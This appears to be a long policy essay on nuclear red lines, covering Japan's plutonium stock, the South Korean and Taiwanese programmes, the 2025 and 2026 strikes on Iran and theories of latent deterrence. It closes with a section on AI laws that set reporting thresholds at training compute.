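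Nobody has produced evidence of postwar weapons work in Japan. Officials studied the option, notably in 1968, 1970 and 1995, and each time concluded that the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits. Albessard takes this as a sign that Japan has repeatedly and deliberately chosen not to build a bomb, rather than merely being averse to it. A bomb program would endanger the American alliance, invite sanctions and leave Japan vulnerable before it had a weapon, because China, North Korea and Russia would notice the work.

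### South Korea and Taiwan

The alliance alone does not explain why Washington accepted Japan's plants, since it forced two other partners to stop much earlier.

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began a secret nuclear weapons program in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops. His government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 made American officials more suspicious of such purchases, and in 1975 they told South Korea to cancel the deal. They threatened to hold up financing for an American power reactor and warned that the security relationship was at risk. South Korea canceled the purchase in January 1976. That May, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned that the United States would review its entire relationship with South Korea if it pursued a bomb.

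Taiwan's program followed China's first nuclear test, in 1964. Taiwan bought a Canadian research reactor similar to the one that made the plutonium for India's explosion, and built a small reprocessing laboratory. In September 1976, under American pressure, it promised not to reprocess. American officials remained suspicious, and in 1977 the Carter administration demanded that Taiwan dismantle the laboratory. Taiwan depended on the United States for arms and for fuel for the power reactors it was building, so it complied.

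In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States. He provided evidence that weapons-related work had continued despite the promise, and the Reagan administration used it to make Taiwan shut down the research reactor and give up its remaining reprocessing equipment.

In both countries the United States acted well before there was a stockpile of plutonium, so it had years of warning. It could also withhold more from them than from Pakistan, which stood to lose aid and aircraft. South Korea could have lost the American troops who helped defend it.

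Carter's officials made Taiwan dismantle a small laboratory in the same year they let Japan start a full-sized plant. The clearest difference is that South Korea and Taiwan had weapons programs, while Japan had no known program. Japan was also richer and harder to coerce, and its plant was already finished. Three cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

South Korea has since become less willing to accept the old limit. Levite and Dalton report that many of its politicians and some former officials now call for "nuclear latency", and say openly that they mean an ability to develop weapons. Japanese governments have always defended their plants as a way to produce energy.

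### China's complaints and the review of the three principles

China objects to Japan's position more strongly than any other government does. Its foreign ministry's *Working Paper on the Issue of Japan's Nuclear Armament* (2026), written for that year's NPT review conference, complained that Japan had stockpiled plutonium "far beyond civilian needs" and was "only inches away from crossing the nuclear threshold". It asked for a timetable to correct the imbalance and for more frequent inspections. At the conference, a Chinese diplomat promised to "resolutely prevent Japan from acquiring nuclear weapons", according to Jiji Press' *China Vows to Block Japan's N-Arms Possession at NPT Meeting*. China repeated its criticism a few days later and a Japanese delegate rebutted it, according to Jiji Press' *China Raps Japan Again at NPT Review Conference* (2026).

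China's complaint about Japan's plutonium stock has some basis. Japan's stated policy is to hold no plutonium without a specific purpose and to reduce its stockpile, but none of its reactors irradiated any new plutonium fuel in 2025. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected that the total would still be about 44.4 tons in March 2026. But China was wrong to say Japan had an operational reprocessing plant, if that meant a plant producing plutonium, because Japan separated none in 2024 or 2025. China is also badly placed to ask for openness, because the Japanese Cabinet Office's comparison of nine countries' civil plutonium at the end of 2024 lists China's own stock as "Unreported".

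On 30 July 2026 a Chinese defense ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, called Japan's nuclear ambition "a red line that should never be crossed", according to Xinhua's *China says Japan's nuclear ambition is "red line"* (2026). He described Japan as a threshold state with a long-standing ability to build a bomb quickly. He cannot have meant that ability as the trigger, because Japan would have crossed the line long before he announced it. "Ambition" might mean a speech, a secret order or the start of construction. Jiang spoke of catastrophic consequences but did not say what China would do.

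Montgomery and Yoshihara (2026), in *Tokyo's Nuclear Dilemma*, expect that if Japan started to build a weapon, China could sanction Japanese companies, try to divide the public and mass forces near disputed islands, and might also strike preemptively. They think Japan would be most vulnerable from the decision to build until it had an arsenal that could survive an attack. If they are right, Japan already faces an unwritten red line somewhere between having the means to build a weapon and starting to build one.

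Jiang was reacting to a debate about a different step, allowing other countries' nuclear weapons into Japan. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that her government might revisit the wording of the three non-nuclear principles when it revised Japan's main security documents. The next month an unnamed adviser reportedly said that Japan "should possess nuclear weapons", after which Takaichi reaffirmed the principles. The serious proposals since then have concerned only the third principle, which bars other countries' weapons. Takaichi had criticized that principle before she took office. On 14 October 2026 she told parliament there was "still room for discussion" about the wording, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026).

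By November the government was leaning toward keeping the principles but adding an exception to let nuclear weapons enter Japan in an emergency, according to *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026), a Jiji Press report. The idea goes back to 2010, when Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada said a government might have to allow a temporary port call by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons if Japan's security depended on it. A senior official wanted the exception stated explicitly, according to Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026). On 26 November a draft by the government's expert panel recommended keeping the "basic philosophy" of the principles, Jiji Press reported in *Japan Panel to Seek Comprehensive Decision on Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (2026). The panel's last meeting could be as early as 7 December,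 and the government was likely to revise the documents later that month.

An American warship carrying nuclear weapons into a Japanese port would not shorten the time Japan needs to build its own bomb, so it would not cross a red line based on plutonium, enrichment or weapons work. China treats the review as evidence of what Japan's leaders want, but a government that trusted its ally's weapons would have less need to build its own. Albessard similarly reads the Japanese debates as an effort to strengthen the alliance.

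### Intent and identity as a second condition

Japan would have crossed a red line based only on capability. The capability lines governments have drawn therefore include a second condition, usually unstated, about which state it is and what it intends. The United States objected to enrichment and reprocessing in countries it suspected of wanting a bomb, or whose bomb it feared, but accepted similar plants in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan.

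Critics call this a double standard. The NPT gives every member without nuclear weapons the same obligations, and a kilogram of plutonium is equally dangerous whoever owns it. If the United States accepts that its allies may keep the means to build a bomb but denies them to its enemies, those enemies have little reason to believe that the rule is about bombs. South Korea's record supports the charge. In 2004 it disclosed that its scientists had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and had used lasers in 2000 to enrich a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77 percent. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer South Korea to the UN Security Council, though it referred Iran in 2006. Iran had hidden whole plants and South Korea only a few experiments, but South Korea's alliances very likely also made a difference.

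Defenders reply that intent and transparency are evidence about danger, and that a government would be foolish to ignore them. Japan declares its plants, admits inspectors, publishes its stocks and debates its policy in public. A state that wanted a bomb could do all of this for a time, but each practice makes weapons work harder to hide. The reply is stronger when it rests on conduct that outsiders can check than when it rests on trust in an ally, because South Korea's alliance with the United States did not stop Park Chung-hee from starting a weapons program.

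Evidence about conduct can also miss a state that wants a weapon. Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa built their weapons outside the NPT, so a rule that exempted only states under full inspection would have applied to them. But it might have exempted Taiwan, which ratified the treaty in 1970, and South Korea, which joined in 1975 while it was still trying to buy the French plant. In both cases, American officials acted on what they had learned or suspected about the government's aims.

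China has asked for its own version of the second condition. In a working paper, it calls on the IAEA to consider the "words and actions" of states when applying safeguards, and cites Japan's wartime aggression, rising military budgets and remarks by nationalist politicians. Chinese and American officials, neither of them neutral, agree that intent matters but reach opposite conclusions about Japan. The public evidence favors the American reading, since Japan's official studies rejected a bomb and most Japanese still want to keep the principles. In a poll cited in Xinhua's *China urges Japanese authorities to stop playing with fire* (2026), 76 percent supported keeping them and 77 percent opposed hosting American weapons under a sharing arrangement.

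Intentions can change faster than a plutonium stock. Govella (2026) reported in *Behind the Headlines* that most Japanese strategic elites surveyed opposed acquiring nuclear weapons, but that their views could shift if South Korea acquired them or the United States reduced its military presence. Tokyo controls neither development. A government that exempts Japan because of its intentions would have to keep checking them. If that government changed its judgment, Japan would already have the plutonium and the warning time would be short.

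### How often a capability line would be wrong

All ten states that have built nuclear weapons had an enrichment or reprocessing plant, so a red line at such plants would have caught all of them, provided that somebody found the plant. It would also have caught many other states. In 2015 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published a dataset of these plants since 1939, including small laboratory ones. It lists roughly thirty countries, about two-thirds of which never built a weapon.

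Outside pressure or force helped to stop South Korea, Taiwan and Iraq, so not all of those twenty or so countries would have been false alarms. A count of finished arsenals leaves out the dangers that successful threats averted. But the others include Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which have run large plants for decades without building a bomb.

A red line that counted only large plants, not laboratories, would produce fewer false alarms, but it would exempt the countries least able to build a bomb soon, and Japan would still be over it. It would also have let Taiwan keep its laboratory. A red line against actual weapons work would exempt Japan on present evidence without any judgment about its character, but inspectors are much less likely to detect that work than a plant the size of Rokkasho.

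## Iran from 2021 to 2026: a threshold state attacked before it had a weapon

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military leaders, and on 22 June the United States bombed three of the sites. Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors had not found it enriching uranium to 90 percent, and American intelligence had not found it building a weapon. Israel and the United States attacked again in February 2026, beginning a much larger war. No government had attacked Israel, Pakistan or Japan in this way for reaching a similar stage.

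### The case for a line at 90 percent

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018. Iran then exceeded the limits one after another, and in April 2021 it began enriching to 60 percent.

Every American president since George W. Bush had kept open the option of using force against an Iranian bomb. Brewer and Miller pointed out in December 2021 that these presidents had mostly not needed to decide what would trigger its use, because Iran was many months or years from having the material for a bomb. By then, Iran was about a month away. President Biden had promised that Iran would "never get a nuclear weapon on my watch". His envoy, Robert Malley, said the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's advances got "too close for comfort". An Iranian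 official could not have worked out from either statement which step to avoid.

Brewer and Miller proposed a red line at enrichment to weapons grade, about 90 percent. They preferred it to a line at assembling a weapon, which is too easy to hide, at testing one, which comes too late, or at installing a set number of centrifuges, which Iran could exceed in steps too small to provoke a response. Ninety percent is the level most people associate with a bomb, and inspectors can measure it. Reagan's 5 percent limit for Pakistan was just as precise, but 90 percent uranium is harder to pass off as civilian fuel than uranium just above 5 percent.

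Weapons-grade enrichment is a prominent line more because of convention than physics. Iran's 60 percent uranium had already received about 209 of the 214 units of separative work needed per kilogram of uranium-235 to reach weapons grade, or nearly 98 percent. Iran could even have used it directly in a crude bomb, without enriching it further.

Brewer and Miller conceded two other gaps. Iran could expel the inspectors, and then nobody could measure the enrichment level. A government can treat expulsion as crossing the red line, but a state may shut inspectors out for other reasons. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026), a study in the Texas National Security Review, reports that Iran shut them out for a day in April 2024, when it expected an Israeli attack.

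The second gap was that Iran could break out between two inspections, a danger an Israeli official had already seen in Netanyahu's 2012 limit. In January 2023, inspectors took samples that contained traces of uranium enriched to almost 84 percent, which Iran blamed on an unintended fluctuation. The public learned of the traces only in February, which gives some idea of how long news of a higher enrichment level could take.

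### Ten bombs' worth of 60 percent uranium

When Brewer and Miller wrote, Iran had less than half a significant quantity of uranium enriched to 60 percent. One significant quantity at that enrichment level is about 42 kilograms. The weights here and below come from IAEA reports.

| Date | Uranium enriched to 60 percent | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 17.7 kg | 0.4 |
| October 2023 | 128.3 kg | 3.1 |
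| February 2024 | 121.5 kg | 2.9 |
| October 2024 | 182.3 kg | 4.4 |
| February 2025 | 274.8 kg | 6.6 |
| 13 June 2025 | 440.9 kg | 10.6 |

Iran diluted a little of the stock in early 2024, after Western officials privately warned it that the stock's growth worried them. From February to June 2025, the stock grew by about 40 kilograms a month, nearly one significant quantity.

The breakout time shrank as well. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put it at one to two weeks in July 2024, and the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at probably less than one week in May 2025. By then, a government that waited for Iran to enrich uranium to 90 percent before acting would have had almost no warning before Iran had the material for its first bomb. Iran would still have needed months to build a weapon, but an attacker could have used that time only if it could find the material.

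American intelligence agencies became less sure about weaponization in 2024. For years they had reported that Iran was not doing the key work needed for "a testable nuclear device". Around March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence noticed Iranian scientists doing computer modeling, metallurgy and work on conventional explosives that could help build a bomb. In July the American agencies dropped that statement from their assessments. Officials said the work could "shrink the knowledge gap" but was not a renewed weapons program. In late 2024 or early 2025, Iran reportedly began looking into a crude device that it could build faster.

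In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. US intelligence agencies had warned that pressure on him to reauthorize it was growing. Iran was shortening the time it would need to build a bomb once ordered to, but as far as the agencies knew, Khamenei had not given the order.

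### The triggers named in June 2025

Netanyahu said on the day of the attack that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken steps to turn it into weapons. He thought Iran might have a weapon in a year, or "within a few months". His trigger combined enriched uranium and steps to weaponize it, and he didn't claim that Iran had a bomb or had enriched to 90 percent. When the fighting ended, Netanyahu (2025) said in *Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion* that Israel had removed two existential threats, nuclear weapons and 20,000 ballistic missiles.

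The United States gave a broader reason for its strike on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The US Mission to the United Nations (2025) told the Security Council that the strike was meant to neutralize the threat that Iran's nuclear program posed to Israel and to international peace. It said the objective was to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity, and called the strike collective self-defense. Iran answered that the UN Charter allows self-defense only after an armed attack.

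Trump told Congress that Iran used the three sites for a nuclear weapons development program, which went further than Gabbard's testimony. When reporters reminded him of her testimony a few days before the strike, he said he did not care what she had said and that he thought Iran was very close to having a weapon.

Israel's stated reasons for attacking did not match the last numerical red line it was known to have set. In 2023, according to The Algemeiner, Israel threatened to strike if Iran enriched uranium above 60 percent. Apart from traces found that January, Iran was not known to have enriched uranium above that level. Iran had far exceeded the amount of uranium that Netanyahu forbade in 2012, but Israel had let that limit lapse years earlier.

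The American case is harder to judge, because the Trump administration had declared more than one line. Trump's standing line was that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon, and Iran had not crossed it. In May 2025, his negotiator Steve Witkoff said on television that enrichment itself was the red line, and that the United States could not accept even 1 percent of an enrichment capability. The strikes were consistent with this second line. But Iran had been enriching uranium since 2006, so it had already crossed the line when Witkoff announced it and could comply only by dismantling its plants. Trump had also given Iran sixty days to reach a deal, and Israel attacked on the sixty-first day.

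### How Iran used its position at the threshold

Iran had tried to prevent such an attack by threatening to build a bomb. Brewer reconstructs the attempt from official statements, intelligence assessments, press reports and conversations with American, European and Middle Eastern officials. He focuses on the period from the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 to Trump's inauguration in January 2025. He describes Iran's defenses as a triad of allied armed groups across the region, missiles and drones, and the ability to build a nuclear weapon.

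Iran used the third of these for several purposes. It threatened to expand its nuclear program if the IAEA's board censured it. It let the United States and Israel infer that it might do the same if they retaliated for attacks by its allies. In April 2024 it also began to threaten openly, for the first time, to build nuclear weapons if Israel struck important targets in Iran.

For about six months Iran's approach seemed to work. The United States did not seek to censure Iran at the IAEA in November 2023 or March 2024, and discouraged its European partners from doing so, partly because it feared Iran would step up enrichment in response. Iran's allies attacked American forces in Iraq and Syria more than 170 times before early February 2024, and the first American reprisals were mild. In January 2024 the head of Iran's nuclear agency, Mohammad Eslami, said on television that Iran had already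 achieved deterrence without weapons. His predecessor, Ali Akbar Salehi, compared a bomb to a car and said Iran had made the engine and the gearbox.

On 1 April Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Syria, and on 13 April Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. Before Israel responded, the commander responsible for protecting Iran's nuclear sites warned that Iran might rethink its nuclear doctrine if Israel attacked them. On 19 April Israel destroyed air-defense equipment near a nuclear site, a smaller strike than Iran had feared. Iran's leaders may have believed that the warning had worked. Other officials made similar threats over the following weeks.

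Over the rest of the year Iran lost most of the other two parts of its triad. Israel killed the leadership of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and destroyed about two thirds of the group's rockets and missiles. Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October but did little damage. On 26 October Israel destroyed Iran's best air-defense systems and twelve mixers that Iran used to make solid missile fuel. In December the Syrian government, Iran's only state ally, fell.

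Iranian officials made far fewer nuclear threats that autumn than in April and May, even though Iran had more reason than before to deter Israel. In October Eslami stressed how many steps Iran would have to take before it could leave the NPT, and pointed to the treaty's ninety-day notice period. Brewer concludes that Iran's leaders had come to believe that the threats invited an attack. The leaders sought talks with European governments, kept enriching and continued the weapons-related research in secret.

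### Why the threat to build failed

A threat to build a bomb in response to an attack works only if the attacker expects to be worse off than if it had waited. The attacker will strike if

(chance of a bomb if it waits − chance of a bomb if it attacks) × harm from a bomb > cost of retaliation and other costs of attacking

A rival's threat to build a bomb if attacked can stop deterring an attack even when it remains just as believable, as these invented figures show. Suppose a government rates the harm from a rival's bomb at 100 and the harm from retaliation at 15. It puts the chance of a bomb at 20 percent if it waits and 30 percent if it attacks, because of the rival's threat. Attacking would add 10 points of expected harm from a bomb and 15 from retaliation, so the government waits. A year later, the rival is closer to a bomb, and the chance if the government waits has risen to 50 percent,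 while the chance if it attacks is still 30 percent. The rival has also lost most of its missiles and allies, which lowers the harm from retaliation to 5. Attacking would now remove 20 points of expected harm from a bomb and add 5 from retaliation, so the threat no longer deters the government.

Brewer gives a similar explanation. Iran's weaponization work made waiting seem more dangerous to Israel, and the damage to Hezbollah and to Iran's missiles and air defenses made attacking seem less risky. Israel had also become more willing to take risks after October 2023. It probably doubted that Iran would carry out its threat, and its intelligence was good enough to make it confident that it would notice in time if Iran rushed to build a bomb.

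Israel considered bombing Iran's enrichment plants in October 2024 but did not. Brewer thinks American pressure explains this better than Iran's threat does. The Biden administration urged Israel not to hit nuclear or oil sites, and Israel needed American weapons. Eight months later, Israel struck nuclear sites with a different president's approval. Iran's threat may still have restrained Israel indirectly in 2024, because the Biden administration worried that Iran might leave the NPT or build a weapon.

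Brewer concludes that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew. That is true, but the loss of Hezbollah and the air defenses would have exposed Iran to attack even if its uranium stock had stayed the same. Brewer explains more convincingly why the threats didn't protect Iran than how much the additional uranium hurt it.

### Theories of latent deterrence

Scholars disagree about whether the ability to build a bomb protects a state that has not built one. Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Influence Without Arms* (2024), describes three ways it might. A state can threaten to build nuclear weapons if it is attacked, which he calls deterrence by proliferation. It can threaten to build them and then use them against the attacker, or it can leave the attacker unsure whether it already has some. Fuhrmann expects latent deterrence to work when the state can produce fissile material, has a lot at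 stake, and has a program that is not clearly meant for weapons. In an earlier statistical study, Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found that countries with nuclear latency were less likely to become targets in disputes.

Iran could produce fissile material, and by June 2025 the survival of its government may have been at stake. American and Israeli intelligence agreed that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb, so on Brewer's reading Iran also met the last condition, ambiguity. Iran should therefore have been able to deter an attack, but it could not. Fuhrmann could reply that Iran's weaponization research had made its purpose too obvious for the program to count as ambiguous. Brewer partly anticipates this when he writes that so close to a weapon, the remaining ambiguity could seem to leaders like "a distinction without a difference". But if a program stops counting as ambiguous whenever a rival feels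 threatened enough to bomb it, the condition cannot help predict an attack.

Fuhrmann's claim is about what is likely, so one failure does not refute it, and Washington's caution in late 2023 partly supports it. Still, Iran was a demanding test, because few states have come as close to a weapon without building one or have threatened so openly to build one.

Tristan Volpe's theory, in *Leveraging Latency* (2023), fits the case better. Volpe argues that states using latency to extract concessions do best at a middle level, around the ability to produce fissile material. Few governments believe a less advanced state's threat to build a bomb, while a more advanced state has trouble convincing them that it won't build one, so they see little point in offering concessions for that promise. Iran had passed the middle level. As it advanced, the United States demanded stricter limits and more openness,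 which Iran's leaders could not accept for domestic political reasons, and the secret research made their assurances less believable. Volpe had only suggested that the same problem might also affect deterrence, so the attack extends his theory to deterrence as much as it confirms it.

In 1997, Kenneth Waltz called arsenals that exist only as a capability "at best a shaky deterrent". Iran's experience fits his view, although Iran relied most heavily on this capability after losing much of its other protection. A threshold state with working air defenses and strong allies might deter an attack more effectively.

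### The wider aims of February 2026

Israel and the United States began the second campaign on 28 February 2026, eight months after Trump said he had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program. In his address, reproduced in Arab News' *Read US President Trump’s statement on Iran in full* (2026), he said he had warned Iran never to resume pursuing nuclear weapons and that it had "attempted to rebuild" its program. He named no enrichment level or quantity of uranium. He also promised to destroy Iran's missiles and navy and to stop its allied groups, and he told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing ended.

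Netanyahu said that Iran was planning to rebuild its nuclear and missile programs deep underground. "If we do not stop them now, they will become invulnerable," he said, according to Associated Press' *Read Netanyahu's full statement on Iran attacks* (2026). This was Barak's old idea of a zone of immunity. The start of that zone depends as much on the attacker's bombs as on the target's actions, so Iran could not have known exactly when it was about to enter it.

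American officials gave the nuclear program varying importance. According to the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026), General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed three non-nuclear military objectives: Iran's missiles and drones, its navy and its defense industry. An American legal statement reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) put preventing nuclear weapons last on its list of aims. In March the US government (2026) told the Security Council that the campaign was the latest stage of the conflict it had reported in June 2025, an argument that required no new trigger.

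If Trump's warning against rebuilding was a red line, it was vague, because clearing a bombed tunnel, making new centrifuges and reopening a plant could all count as rebuilding. Inspectors could not confirm whether Iran had crossed it, since they had not been allowed into the bombed sites after the first attack. Brewer attributes the war to Iran's weakness, the mass protests there early that year and concern that Iran was restoring its military strength. The evidence supports him. Enforcing a nuclear limit would not require sinking Iran's navy, and Trump's appeal to Iranians to overthrow their rulers gave those rulers no way to comply.

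### The memorandum and the missing uranium

Iran struck American bases and energy sites in the Gulf and shut the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the world's oil. A ceasefire took effect in April, and the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding in mid-June. Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions but not end them permanently, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Iran would dilute the uranium on its own territory under IAEA supervision, and the two sides had sixty days to negotiate a final agreement, as Today.az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026) reported.

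American officials called the promise to dilute a major win. Dilution would have helped, but less than the word suggests, because uranium diluted to 5 percent would retain much of the enrichment work Iran's centrifuges had done. But Iran would need working centrifuges to enrich it again, and the 2025 strikes had destroyed or badly damaged all three known operating enrichment plants.

The text also committed Iran only to discussing a mechanism for dealing with the uranium, and the two governments soon disagreed over whether inspectors could check Iran's compliance. On 22 June an Iranian spokesman denied any new commitment to the IAEA, according to Press TV's *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026). The sixty days ended on 17 August without a final deal. By late August the talks had stalled after renewed escalation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief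 calls on U.S., Iran to resume negotiations* (2026).

Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where the uranium is. Much of it was probably in tunnels at Isfahan that American bombs could not reach. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance and asked for access as soon as possible. It also asked for the design of another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit that plant on the day Israel attacked, and the IAEA does not know whether the bombing damaged it. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) suggests the agency fears Iran may be moving uranium there.

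At the IAEA's board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany said that inspectors had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Inspectors weighed the uranium regularly before June 2025. A new red line, set at 90 percent enrichment or at a particular quantity of uranium, would be much harder to verify now than when Brewer and Miller proposed theirs.

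Trump said on 12 November that he did not need a deal. The Arms Control Association treats the war as having ended with the June memorandum, but *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026) described it in mid-November as nearly nine months old and deadlocked. According to the article, Trump had become convinced more bombing would not change the outcome and was relying on a naval blockade to force nuclear concessions. Iran's leaders wanted the United States to move first. The secretary of Iran's national security council, Mohsen Rezaei, repeated that the enriched uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

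In early December the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, suggested that Iran reopen the strait and that the United States in return accept Iran's right to enrich uranium for civilian purposes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens*. The United States would have to give up Witkoff's red line against any enrichment and negotiate a limit instead, much as it had in the 2015 deal. 凤凰网's *古特雷斯提出美伊谈判妥协方案* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the broadcaster Phoenix, said Guterres did not expect talks to restart soon.

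### Enforcement, or a reason to build faster

Supporters of the 2025 strikes can say that two governments finally enforced a capability line. Reagan had let Pakistan cross one without a penalty, and Iran had advanced for years while other countries issued warnings. The attack wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants before it had a weapon. Brewer also thinks that the prospect of detection and attack had already made Iran's leaders doubt that a dash for a bomb would succeed. Other governments considering threshold status now know that it can lead to an attack.

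But the attack looks more like preventive war than the enforcement of a red line, which is supposed to offer safety to a rival that stays below it. Iran enriched uranium to no more than 60 percent, apart from the traces in 2023, and as far as American intelligence knew, it had not ordered a weapon. Israel attacked because of a combination of uranium and research that it had not publicly declared as a limit, while the United States enforced a ban on enrichment that was a few weeks old. A government studying the case could learn that being at the threshold is dangerous, but not how far below the threshold it would be safe.

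Critics fear other states will conclude that they should build a bomb quickly, since Iran had only the means to make one and was attacked twice. North Korea built its weapons and has not faced anything similar. The strikes killed Khamenei, who had suspended the weapons program in 2003 and apparently had not revived it. His successors control a stock of uranium that nobody is inspecting and have more reason than he did to want a deterrent.

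This second lesson is less clear than it sounds, because an attack is most tempting when a country is dashing for a bomb. Iran's leaders had the material in 2024 but judged the dash too risky, with Israeli intelligence deep inside their government. A country that expects neither close surveillance nor an attack may judge differently. Some of the countries most likely to try are American allies, such as South Korea, which Washington would find easier to pressure than to bomb.

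Eighteen months is too short to see which lesson other governments have drawn, especially since those that decide to build a bomb will try to hide it. They could enrich uranium at a small secret site from the start, which would avoid both Iran's mistake of openly stopping short of a weapon and the risk of racing to build one from an inspected plant.

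## AI lines drawn at training compute

Netanyahu in 2012 and the negotiators of 2015 based their limits for Iran on enriched uranium, which inspectors could measure. Legislators seeking a measurable limit for AI have mostly chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training an advanced model takes an enormous number of operations, which can be performed only on expensive chips, and the developer knows roughly how many it will need before it starts. Under the laws that use training compute, a company that crosses the line must report and take precautions. Researchers have also drafted a treaty under which states would enforce a compute ceiling against one another, if necessary by force, but no government has adopted it.

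### Counting the operations

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

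The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Six times the product of these two numbers is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the line in EU law and about a thirtieth of the one in California and New York. The same calculation for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European line and below the American ones.

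An outsider can easily miscalculate a model's training compute. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small share of them for each token. Anyone who used the total in the formula would get about 6 × 10^25 operations and wrongly put the model over the European line. The formula also leaves out most later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it toward whatever scored well.

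### Reporting duties in Europe and the United States

| Law | Line | Main duties above the line | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents | Enforcement due from August 2026 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Report training plans, security measures and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
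| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the line or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such risks, and the Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the line dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. In July, an amending regulation postponed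 some of the Act's other deadlines, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

President Biden's order of October 2023 set the American line ten times higher. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the line was only 10^23, because officials thought a much smaller model of this kind could be dangerous. The IAEA similarly uses a smaller significant quantity for plutonium than for uranium. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

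California then adopted 10^26 as well. Its law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The law covers a developer that "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, so it can apply before training ends. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of any risks from their internal use of the models.

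New York's law uses the same definition, according to the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers must file a disclosure statement, mostly covering ownership and contact details, before they develop or operate a model above the line in New York. Legislators cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. Both states' laws face federal opposition. In December 2025, Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome, according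 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

A company that trains a model above one of these lines breaks the law only if it then fails to file a report, tells regulators something false or neglects a required precaution. The lines are triggers, like Netanyahu's 240 kilograms, but the consequences of crossing them are closer to an IAEA inspection than to an air strike.

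### A treaty with a ceiling

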